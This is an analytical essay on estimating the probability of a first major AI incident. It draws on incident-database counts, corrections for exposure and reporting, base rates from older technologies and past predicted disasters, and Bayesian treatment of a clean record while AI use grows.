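The OECD's automated monitor uses a news service to group articles about the same event and language models to classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD changed this method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events since, so some of the growth across that date may come from the change. The system collects articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage of a court case or an anniversary can produce a new entry for an old incident.

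Duplicate entries and general articles about a problem can greatly inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries grew almost tenfold while individual cases tripled, from a very small base.

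Including hazards further raises the monitor's overall total. In November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips and a protest on the day of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, neither of which had harmed anyone. The monthly peak of 435 excludes hazards, so it is the better figure for the trend argument, though it still includes duplicates.

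### Use, risk per use and reporting

The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, on how often each use causes harm, and on how many of the harmful events somebody records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

The count rose 55%, from 233 to 362. If the use of AI doubled over the same period and the share of incidents recorded stayed constant, harm per use fell by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78) even though the count rose. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The values in the first two columns are invented, and those in the last two are calculated from them.

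| Use of AI | Share of harmful events recorded | Harm per use | Harmful events in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Unchanged | −22% | +55% |
| Doubles | Rises by a quarter | −38% | +24% |
| Doubles | Rises by 55% | −50% | Unchanged |
| Rises by 30% | Unchanged | +20% | +55% |

Total harm matters more than harm per use for predicting when a major AI incident will happen. Critics of the trend argument often consider only harm per use, which is the right measure of whether AI is getting safer. But an AI system that is 22% safer per use and used twice as much has more chances to cause a disaster than before. Growth in use therefore doesn't weaken the trend argument, but growth in reporting does, because it raises the count even if no more incidents are happening.

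ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so chatbot use has probably more than doubled, although many incidents involve other kinds of AI. Changes in reporting are harder to measure. TIME notes that the increase in incidents partly reflects more media coverage, but nobody has established how much.

Stanford HAI's report includes a survey of business leaders, which does not rely on press coverage. The share of organisations that reported AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is consistent with a real increase concentrated in a minority of organisations, though 8% of a survey is a small group, and firms may also have become better at noticing incidents.

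Estimates of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide show how growth in use can be separated from changes in how often chatbots respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues combined user numbers with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and with OpenAI's tests of how often its models respond badly. They estimated that American users had 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded harmfully in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to a third, while the number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%.

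Those estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty in its inputs, the team gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks usually go unreported. This is a serious gap for forecasters because a large cyberattack is among the most likely forms of a major incident.

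The OECD has tried a simpler correction: dividing incidents by all news about AI. It notes on its monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". An earlier analysis of the same data found the share stable. Either way, the rising count is not evidence that a growing share of AI news is about harm. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A large stock market flotation produces thousands of articles but no additional use of AI, so the share could fall even while AI became more dangerous. Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage rose for some, fell for others and fluctuated for the rest.

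### A test against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check a news-based count against official records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to test methods that health agencies apply to incomplete disease data.

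Their method makes three corrections. To correct for delay, they measured how long past incidents had taken to appear in the AI Incident Database, 170 days on average for self-driving cars, and used those delays to estimate how many recent incidents were still missing. To correct for exposure, they divided incidents by miles driven. To correct for media attention, they used Google searches to remove the part of a rise in incidents that followed public interest. They applied this last correction only to a second case, deepfakes, because they judged that bursts of attention to car crashes were too short to matter.

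The database contributes to the attention problem. In February 2026, its blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a headline citing a "study" for the claim that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale.

The database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. From January 2019, when the comparison begins, it recorded at most four a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

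The researchers also assigned each month in both series to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and direction of the count. The phases agreed in 15% of months, when chance alone would have produced about 10%. A search for sudden shifts found three in the database and five in the official reports, and only two of them coincided. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

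Part of this mismatch is unsurprising, because the state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database series also appears to include Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, neither of which would be in the official data. A better test would compare only serious crashes in the same places. Still, someone following the database's count would have learned almost nothing about whether collisions in California were rising.

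Correcting for exposure gave a weaker result than the paper suggests. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count was flat and incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A trend at least that strong would appear about a quarter of the time even if the rate per mile had not changed. The cars may have become safer, but the data don't establish that they did.

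Raw counts can also lag behind changes in risk. After the corrections, the deepfake series jumped in March 2022, about a year before recorded incidents surged. The measure of exposure was crude, since it relied on how many users had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, but the result is still a reminder that a flat count does not guarantee a stable risk.

The researchers conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents get reported. They recommend that panels of experts interpret the counts. To demonstrate this, they used the database's entries to identify the main changes in California's self-driving industry, including Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023. They already knew this history, so the exercise shows little about how well experts would do with a new technology.

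### Reports that the law requires

A sudden change in mandatory reports is much stronger evidence than a change in news coverage. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to 52. Japanese companies were legally required to report such breaches in both periods, and the number of companies cannot have changed much in half a year, so companies almost certainly discovered far more breaches.

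It is less clear how much of the rise is due to AI. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches may have involved AI, but that doesn't show how many would have happened without it. The reports may not be independent, since a single break-in at a company that stores data for 300 clients could produce 300 reports. The figures also don't measure damage, so a count of 830 could consist of small leaks or ruinous ones.

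Even with these caveats, the Japanese figures should affect a forecast more than the AI Incident Database's 55% does. They cover cyberattacks, where the usual correction for exposure fails, and they measure total events, which is what a forecaster needs. Security companies also publish counts of attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites one from CrowdStrike, which saw an 89% yearly increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI. But that figure depends on which attacks the company detects and how it recognises the use of AI, and both may have changed.

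### Forecasting the counts themselves

The database's yearly totals are fairly predictable. One forecasting project used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The method assumes that the number of incidents each year varies randomly around an expected number, which follows a curve over time. The project let the curve bend in 2021, when growth picked up, and gave recent years more weight.

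The project tested the model by predicting each year's total using only data from earlier years. The model predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, compared with 98, 149 and 215 in the project's data. (The AI Index gives 233 for 2024.) The average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. The model's median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030 (90% range roughly 1,250 to 2,500).

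Every test prediction was too low, and so was the forecast for 2025, when the database recorded 362 incidents. Four misses in the same direction suggest that the model underestimates growth. A plain Poisson model also underestimates random variation. For an expected count of 120, its standard deviation is about 11, but the 2023 total was 29 above the expected count. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance in their own incident data was 12 to 14 times what a Poisson model assumes. The project widened its forecast ranges to allow for this, but it chose the width so that all three test years would fall inside, so those years can't independently test the ranges.

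The main problem, which a better model would not solve, is that the project predicts how many events volunteers will submit and editors will accept, rather than how many major incidents will happen. Even if its median for 2030 is exactly right, the number of major incidents that year could be zero or five.

### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

Each incident in the database counts once, however severe it is. In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, a scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy to collect money for a vet and the strike on the school in Minab each count as one incident. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the proportion of incidents that are severe is constant, which is a premise of the trend argument.

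The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify every incident in the database and rate the severity of the harm in categories such as physical injury and financial loss. The number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. The total number of recorded incidents rose by 56% between those two years, so the severe share grew by roughly a quarter. This gives some support to the trend argument, and even suggests that assuming a constant share is too optimistic. But "moderate" harm in two categories is much less severe than 100 deaths, and the press may have given more attention to serious cases.

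In the tracker's data, the share of incidents in the "unacceptable" class of the EU's AI Act has risen each year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025. That class consists of uses the law prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation. A prohibited use can do very little damage, so the rising share doesn't show that incidents are becoming more harmful.

The mix of causes has changed in a way that weakens the argument. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused deliberately. The share due to AI systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. In the regression project's data, incidents involving malicious actors rose from 39 in 2023 to 83 in 2024, which was two-thirds of the total increase. Failures and limitations of AI systems rose only 18%, from 34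 to 40. In a later version of the data, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed, malicious actors accounted for 567 of 1,498 incidents and system failures for 314.

Many of the incidents behind the growth had little chance of becoming major ones. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice to extort $13,000 from her family does real harm, but each such crime is a separate event, however many occur. A single cyberattack can spread to thousands of organisations, yet the tracker places cyberattacks in the same broad category as scams. A forecaster would learn more from separate counts of cyberattacks and of failures in systems that control physical equipment than from the total.

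In the opening calculation, the chance of a major incident in 2026 or 2027 falls from 51% to 37% if incidents of the kinds that could become major increase by 18% a year instead of 55%. The 18% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single year. The assumed severe share has a much larger effect. With growth at 55%, a share of one in 10,000 gives a 13% chance and a share of one in 500 gives 94%. The databases are little help in narrowing that range because so few of their entries come near the threshold.

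## Base rates from other technologies and from disasters that were predicted

Incident databases contain too few severe cases to show how often AI causes a disaster, so some people look at older technologies instead. In June 2025 Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, compared language models with railways and aviation in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*. He counted seventeen years from the first public passenger locomotive, in September 1825, to a derailment near Paris in May 1842 that killed at least fifty people. He counted eleven years from the first passenger flight, in May 1908, to the crash of a flight to Milan that killed "all twelve passengers". Goedecke gives no date for the first AI disaster, but adding his intervals to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put it in mid-2039 based on railways or early 2034 based on aviation.

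His dates are right, but some details need correcting. Estimates of the death toll near Paris range from 52 to 200. The aeroplane, a Caproni that crashed at Verona on 2 August 1919, killed between 14 and 17 people, including two crew. Twelve days earlier, an airship caught fire over Chicago and fell into a bank, killing 13.

The size of the disasters matters more. The Verona crash killed far fewer than the 100 people required for a major incident. No airliner accident killed that many until June 1956, when two aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon and 128 people died. Counting only accidents that large lengthens aviation's wait from 11 years to 48. The railway wait is unclear because the derailment killed at least 100 people only if one of the higher estimates is right. If it killed about 52, railways took about 40 years or longer to have an accident that killed 100.

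### Start dates and technologies without a disaster

The result also depends on which year is counted as the start. Engineers ran a steam locomotive in 1804, two decades before the public could ride behind one, and the first railway between two large cities opened in 1830. The table gives three possible start years for six technologies. The years of mass use are rough judgements.

| Technology | Invention | First public service or sale | Mass use | First major disaster | Wait from each start, in years |
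|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1804 | 1825 | 1830 | 1842, near Paris | 38, 17, 12 |
| Passenger aeroplanes | 1903 | 1914 | 1936 | 1956, Grand Canyon | 53, 42, 20 |
| Airships | 1852 | 1910 | Never | None by 1937 | 85, 27 (no disaster) |
| Nuclear power | 1942 | 1954 | 1970 | 1979, Three Mile Island | 37, 25, 9 |
| Software-controlled radiotherapy | 1976 | 1982 | 1990 | None by 2026 | 50, 44, 36 (no disaster) |
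| Networked software | 1969 | 1989 | 1995 | 2017, NotPetya | 48, 28, 22 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, killed nobody directly, but the clean-up cost almost $1 billion and the owner lost a nearly new reactor. For networked software, the first major disaster could instead be the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. Common estimates of its damage run to several billion dollars, but they are poorly documented.

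Airships never had a major disaster by the standard used here, which is surprising given how often people warn of a Hindenburg moment for AI. The deadliest airship accident, the loss of the US Navy's Akron in 1933, killed 73 people.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Its makers had replaced mechanical safety locks with software. Engineers still study the case, but no single episode involving radiotherapy machines is known to have killed 100 people.

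A forecaster who leaves out the two technologies without a major disaster will overestimate the risk. For the other four, the times from first public service to first major disaster add up to 112 years, which gives a rate of 4/112, or 0.036 a year. But a major disaster could also have happened during the airships' 27 years or the radiotherapy machines' 44, so those years belong in the denominator. Including them lowers the rate to 4/183, or 0.022 a year, and the chance of a first major disaster within three years from 10% to 6%.

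The choice of start year has a similar effect. With all six technologies, the rate is 0.013 a year counting from invention. Counting from mass use, it is 0.040, leaving out airships, which never reached mass use. These rates give three-year chances of 4% and 11%. Replacing NotPetya with ILOVEYOU raises the 11% to 14%.

Even a list with two quiet technologies is biased, because people remember airships and the Therac-25 for their accidents. Hardly anyone would think of comparing AI with microwave ovens, MRI scanners or contact lenses, since none of them has had a famous disaster. If a forecaster adds five such technologies with 50 quiet years each, an invented but modest number, the rate falls to 4/433, or 0.009 a year, and the three-year chance falls to 3%.

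Some forecasters ask whether a technology ever has a disaster, instead of when. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses a standard formula for this that works even when the record contains no disasters. It adds half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the count, so the estimate is (disasters + 0.5) / (technologies + 1). For the six technologies in the table, the formula gives 4.5/7, or 64%. Adding 14 technologies that had no disaster lowers the estimate to 4.5/21, or 21%.

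Contact lenses can't spread from one user to another or shut down a hospital, so their safety record is weak evidence about a technology like AI that can. This is a reason to include in the base rate only technologies that could plausibly harm many people at once, but the forecaster should choose them before checking whether they had a disaster.

### Counting use instead of years

An estimate of how often nuclear accidents happen depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts calendar years or exposure, meaning the time reactors have spent running. The Chernobyl accident came 32 years after the first nuclear power station opened, and Fukushima came 25 years after Chernobyl, so the second wait was shorter in calendar years. But the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 4,000 years before Chernobyl and ran for about another 10,500 before Fukushima, which makes the second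 wait more than twice as long in running time.

For AI the difference could be even larger, because use is growing so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the first major incident comes when cumulative use since 2022 reaches eight times its present level. If cumulative use doubles every year, that takes three years. If AI use instead continues at its average rate for the past four years, it takes 28 years.

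The six technologies have no comparable unit of use. A train journey, a reactor-year and a chatbot conversation carry very different risks, and a billion conversations about recipes may be less dangerous than one agent with access to a power grid. Counting use works well within one technology, but a figure for railways can't be applied to AI. Counting use does suggest that waits of 17 to 42 years are too long for AI, which reached hundreds of millions of people within three years of ChatGPT's release.

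### Disasters that experts called likely

People have also predicted disasters that did not happen, and a major AI incident might turn out to be one of these. Nuclear terrorism is the best-documented example. In 2004 Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, wrote that terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within a decade unless governments did much more to prevent it. He bet $51 against colleagues' $49 that it would happen before 31 December 2014, and lost. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018), an article looking back at the forecast, put the odds of an attack by the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher", but none occurred in that period either.

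Allison defended the first forecast by comparing it to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. One tail is very little evidence against those odds, and he argued that proving him wrong would take a lifetime of quiet decades. This is roughly true if his estimate is judged on its own, since two quiet decades have a 24% chance at his odds (0.49 × 0.49). But a forecaster can also compare his estimate with a lower one. At 5% a decade, for example, the chance of two quiet decades is 90%. That makes the record nearly four times as likely under the lower estimate, so someone who began with equal confidence in both should now give Allison's only about a 21% chance of being right.

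Allison's better defence is that his warning may have worked. He lists more than 50 civilian research reactors that operators shut down or converted to safer fuel, and more than a dozen countries that gave up all their weapons-usable material. The 2004 forecast applied only if governments did not take significant further action, and they did take some, so it is hard to say how wrong he was. The second forecast is harder to excuse, because he made it after reviewing those measures. He said it rested on gut feeling, and conceded that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

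Other experts' estimates varied widely. The physicist Richard Garwin told members of Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion within the next year was 20%, or possibly 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog about nuclear weapons, replied that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years and suggested about 2% a year instead. Garwin's estimate covered only one year, but if the chance had stayed at 20%, the probability of going the next 19 years without such an explosion would have been 1.4%. At 2% a year, it would have been 68%.

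Estimates were more moderate in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which collected answers from 85 specialists in weapons and national security. Their median estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%, and the average was 29%. The median was also 20% for a biological attack with many deaths, and 40% for a radiological "dirty bomb" that affected a major part of a city. None of the three happened. If the risks were independent, the median estimates implied a 38% chance of that outcome, so it counts only slightly against the experts.

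The survey's question about the number of new nuclear states is a better test because each answer can be checked against the actual number. Of the 77 experts who responded, 69 (about 90%) expected at least two new nuclear states within ten years. At most one appeared, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006.

### When the definition decides

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The report predicted that, unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Commissioner Henry Sokolski disclosed that the underlying government estimate could cover a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Most readers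 of the prediction had probably imagined thousands of deaths.

In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a US senator. Nobody died. The attack might be enough to make the forecast true on its loosest reading, but the forecast failed on the reading that made headlines.

Graham defended the low threshold on the grounds that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. That is a fair point about the harm small attacks can do. The letters would also be a major incident under the money threshold used here, if the cost of decontaminating buildings counts as direct damage and is high enough to meet it.

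Warnings about cyberattacks have a more mixed record. *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* found the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in press archives as early as June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch used it in a warning. In October 2012, US defence secretary Leon Panetta warned that a cyberattack could be "as destructive as the terrorist attack of 9/11" (U.S. Army, *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, 2012). *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, an essay on 25 years of such warnings, found that officials often did not specify who might attack and offered little evidence, and that the press repeated their claims uncritically.

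Large cyberattacks did happen, but they looked different from those predicted. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Estimates of its cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. NotPetya followed in June, spreading from a Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. According to Fortune (2018), the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Six large victims put their combined losses at nearly $2.3 billion, including lost sales.

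Neither attack caused the death and destruction on the scale of Pearl Harbor that the warnings had predicted. But a forecaster who asked in 1996 when a cyberattack would first do $1 billion of damage would have had an answer within 21 years. Sceptics were right to doubt the catastrophe, but would have been wrong to doubt that a major incident would happen. This is the most relevant precedent for AI, because public warnings about AI also tend to describe the largest events, while smaller ones would still meet the threshold for a major incident.

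The three threats give a rough base rate for predicted disasters. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the 22 years since Allison's forecast, or a mass-casualty biological attack in the 21 years since Lugar's survey. The billion-dollar cyberattack came 21 years after Deutch's warning. That is one event in a combined 64 years, which is a rate of 0.016 a year, or a 5% chance in three years.

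The record of predicted disasters is biased, because people who want to show that experts exaggerate tend to collect predictions that failed. But engineers warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before Katrina did, and epidemiologists warned of a respiratory pandemic before COVID-19. Past data can also understate how large a disaster can be. No terrorist attack recorded before 11 September 2001 was close in size to the attacks of that day, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest terrorist event on record, according to *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012).

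### Whether AI has a reference class at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that no reference class can support a probability. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents because, in their view, none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Without a comparable past event or a reliable theory, they say, a probability is a guess, and governments should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses.

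Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and physics links the two. AI has thousands of small incidents too, such as fake videos, but no known law connects their number to the number of disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the difficulty of estimating risk from past cases as a matter of degree. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident to within perhaps 20%, whichever past drivers they use, but political events are harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, replies that even political events belong to wider classes. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, for example, but it could also have been classed as a failed negotiation or as a country withdrawing from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that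 such comparisons can work in politics, but consider extinction far more unusual.

A major incident is much less unusual than extinction. Accidents that kill 100 people and cyberattacks that cost $1 billion have happened many times without AI, and an AI system could cause one through the same aircraft, hospitals and computer networks. Forecasting such an incident doesn't require a view about superintelligence, so the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for thinking past events are uninformative doesn't apply.

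Another part of their argument is weaker at this scale. They imagine a forecaster who knows every probability exactly but never reports anything below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person exaggerates small risks. The number needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the minimum, so it falls to about ten thousand for someone who never goes below 10%. That is still a lot, but a forecasting tournament could collect that many. A track record could therefore reveal, at least in principle, that a forecaster exaggerates 3% risks as 10%.

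A milder form of their objection still holds. Choosing a different start year for the same technologies tripled the rate, and adding uneventful ones more than halved it. These differences are far larger than the 20% for car insurance. Freitas-Groff calls the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that setting them out shows which ones a person must believe in to reach a high or low number. He treats the results as a starting point for adjustment.

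The same document partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction. Depending on the reference class, its estimated chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600. For a major incident within three years, estimates from the reference classes considered so far differ by a factor of about five.

### The range, and reasons to distrust it

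Companies are adding AI to computer systems that already suffer very large losses. The classes above leave this out because they all treat AI as a new technology that has not yet had its first disaster. Since the start of 2017, at least four cyberattacks have each directly cost a billion dollars or more: NotPetya, the attack on the American medical payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, and the thefts from Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026. That is about 0.4 a year. If AI becomes a main cause of one in ten such attacks, this source alone would add 0.04 major AI incidents a year, or 0.1 if the share is one in four. Both shares are assumptions.

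| Reference class | Rate per year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Six technologies, from first public service, plus five quiet ones (assumed) | 0.009 | 3% |
| Six technologies, from invention | 0.013 | 4% |
| Three disasters that experts predicted | 0.016 | 5% |
| Six technologies, from first public service | 0.022 | 6% |
| Five technologies, from mass use | 0.040 | 11% |
| Billion-dollar cyberattacks, one in ten caused mainly by AI (assumed) | 0.04 | 11% |
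| Billion-dollar cyberattacks, one in four caused mainly by AI (assumed) | 0.1 | 26% |

A reasonable starting estimate is a chance of about 3% to 26% that a major AI incident will happen in the next three years. The upper half of that range deserves more weight than a count of the table's rows would give it, because AI has spread faster than any technology listed there and criminals already use it.

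The individual figures are uncertain. Only four of the six technologies had a first disaster, so chance alone gives a 90% range of 2% to 14% around the 6% estimate. That range doesn't account for doubt about which technologies belong on the list. The hazard rate may also change over time. A technology's early years can be its most dangerous, because people don't understand it well yet, or its safest, because few people rely on it.

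The first major AI incident may already have happened, sooner than these reference classes would suggest. If the Minab school strike turns out to count, it came a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. The shortest wait in the table is nine years, and only if nuclear power is counted from 1970.

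## Estimating a rate for an event that has not happened, while deployment grows

Base rates from older technologies leave out AI's own record. Unless the Minab strike or the Binance theft turns out to count, no major incident has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release. A clean record is some evidence of low risk, but four years is a short time, and people used AI far less in the first year than in the last.

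### What four clean years rule out

At a constant hazard rate, the chance of a clean record is

exp(−rate × exposure)

where exposure is, for now, simply the number of years. At 0.1 a year, the highest rate among the reference classes above, four clean years had a 67% chance of happening. At 0.009 a year, the lowest, they had a 96% chance. A forecaster who thought those two rates equally likely in 2022 should therefore now give the lower one about 59%, which is a small change for four years of evidence.

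The record is strong evidence against very high rates. At 0.9 major incidents a year, which corresponds to a 60% chance of at least one within a year, the chance of four years without one would be less than 3%. This doesn't refute the industry insiders who expected a major incident within 12 months, because they were forecasting the coming year, not estimating the rate since 2022.

Statisticians often summarise a record with no events by the highest rate still compatible with it. By convention, they rule out any rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting the probability of no events, exp(−rate × exposure), equal to 0.05 gives rate × exposure = 2.996, so the limit is roughly 3 divided by the exposure, which is known as the "rule of three". Four years without a major incident give a limit of 0.75 a year, which would mean a 53% chance of a major incident in any one year.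 Lowering the limit to 0.1 a year takes 30 years without an incident, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 300.

The rule does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.75. To say how likely a rate is, a forecaster also needs a prior, which is a view of which rates were plausible before the record began.

### From a clean record to a chance for next year

The oldest method of this kind is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. If an event has not happened in N trials, his rule gives it a chance of 1/(N + 2) on the next trial. With each year as a trial, four years without the event give it a 1/6 chance, or 17%, of happening in the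 fifth.

The answer depends slightly on the length of a trial. If a trial is a month, 48 have passed without an event, and the chance of one in the next 12 is 12/61, or just under 20%. A worse problem is that the rule assigns high probabilities before there is any evidence. With yearly trials, it would have put the chance of a major AI incident at 50% in the first year and 80% within four years. With monthly trials, the four-year figure would have been 98%.

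A more flexible method avoids trials and puts the prior on the rate itself, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. Each curve has two settings, a and b. Roughly, the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen a events in an exposure of b, so their average estimate of the rate is a/b. A clean exposure E adds E to b and leaves a unchanged. The chance of getting through a further exposure F without an event is exp(−rate × F), averaged over all the rates that the forecaster still considers possible. For a gamma distribution this average has a simple form, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one event:

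P = 1 − ((b + E) / (b + E + F))^a

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this formula in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* to work out how much we can trust a program that has not failed during a long test.

The flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible and corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. After four years without an incident, the fraction in brackets is 4/5, so the chance of one in year five is 20%. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low rates and corresponds to a = 1/2 and b = 0. The square root of 4/5 is 0.894, so the chance is 11%. Statisticians use both priors to represent ignorance, but the flat prior gives nearly twice the risk on the same evidence.

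Littlewood and Strigini point out that setting both a and b close to zero, which might seem more neutral because it relies more on the data, fails when the record contains no events. The chance of a future event then goes to zero along with a, even if the record covers only a week. If the record did contain one major incident, a would rise by one, and the flat prior would give 36% for year five instead of 20%.

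### Why growth can outweigh the record

Now suppose that AI use doubles every year. If the first year's use is one unit, the four years without a major incident contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, for a total of 15, and year five will contain 16. With E = 15 and F = 16, the chance of a major incident in year five is 52% under the flat prior and 30% under the Jeffreys prior.

Use in year five exceeds the total for the previous four years because each number in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is one more than the sum of the numbers before it. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after ten clean years of doubling, the flat prior would still give a 50% chance of an incident in year eleven. The rule of three becomes useless as well. Its upper limit of 3/15 incidents per unit allows 3.2 expected incidents over the 16 units in year five, and as long as use doubles every year, no clean record can bring the limit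 on expected incidents for the next year below three.

These estimates assume that each use of AI stays equally dangerous. If the risk per use halves every year while use doubles, each year carries the same risk, and the chances return to 20% and 11%. The table shows cases between and beyond these two, all with invented growth rates.

| Use of AI each year | Risk per use each year | Year five, flat prior | Year five, Jeffreys prior |
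|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 20% | 11% |
| Doubles | Halves | 20% | 11% |
| Doubles | Falls by a quarter | 38% | 22% |
| Doubles | Constant | 52% | 30% |
| Doubles | Rises by half | 67% | 43% |

Growth also makes the starting date matter less. If use is constant, a forecaster who starts in late 2012, when neural networks had just begun to win image-recognition contests, has 14 years without an incident and gets 7% under the flat prior. One who starts in late 2024, shortly before AI agents reached ordinary customers, has two such years and gets 33%. If use doubles every year, the same starting dates give 50% and 57%, because the early years contain so little of the total use. The forecast then depends on the growth rate instead, which people can at least measure.

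### Which measure of use tracks the danger

The number of users is the easiest figure to find. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly user counts OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT: 100 million in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. The count more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and has grown by half since.

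These figures can replace the invented ones. If each autumn's count stands for a whole year of use, the four years without a major incident total 2,350 million user-years. If use grows another 50%, year five will add 1,800 million, and the chance of a major incident that year is 43% under the flat prior and 25% under the Jeffreys prior. If the number of users stops growing, the chances are 34% and 19%.

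In a count of weekly users, someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone whose agent works all day. The difference in how much such users do is growing. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes personal agents, called dots, that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 and has since opened to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. A dot is always on and acts without a prompt. With the user's permission it can sign in to accounts on websites, and it can pay for purchases if the user confirms each one. A subscriber who starts using a dot may add hundreds of actions a day without changing the number of weekly users.

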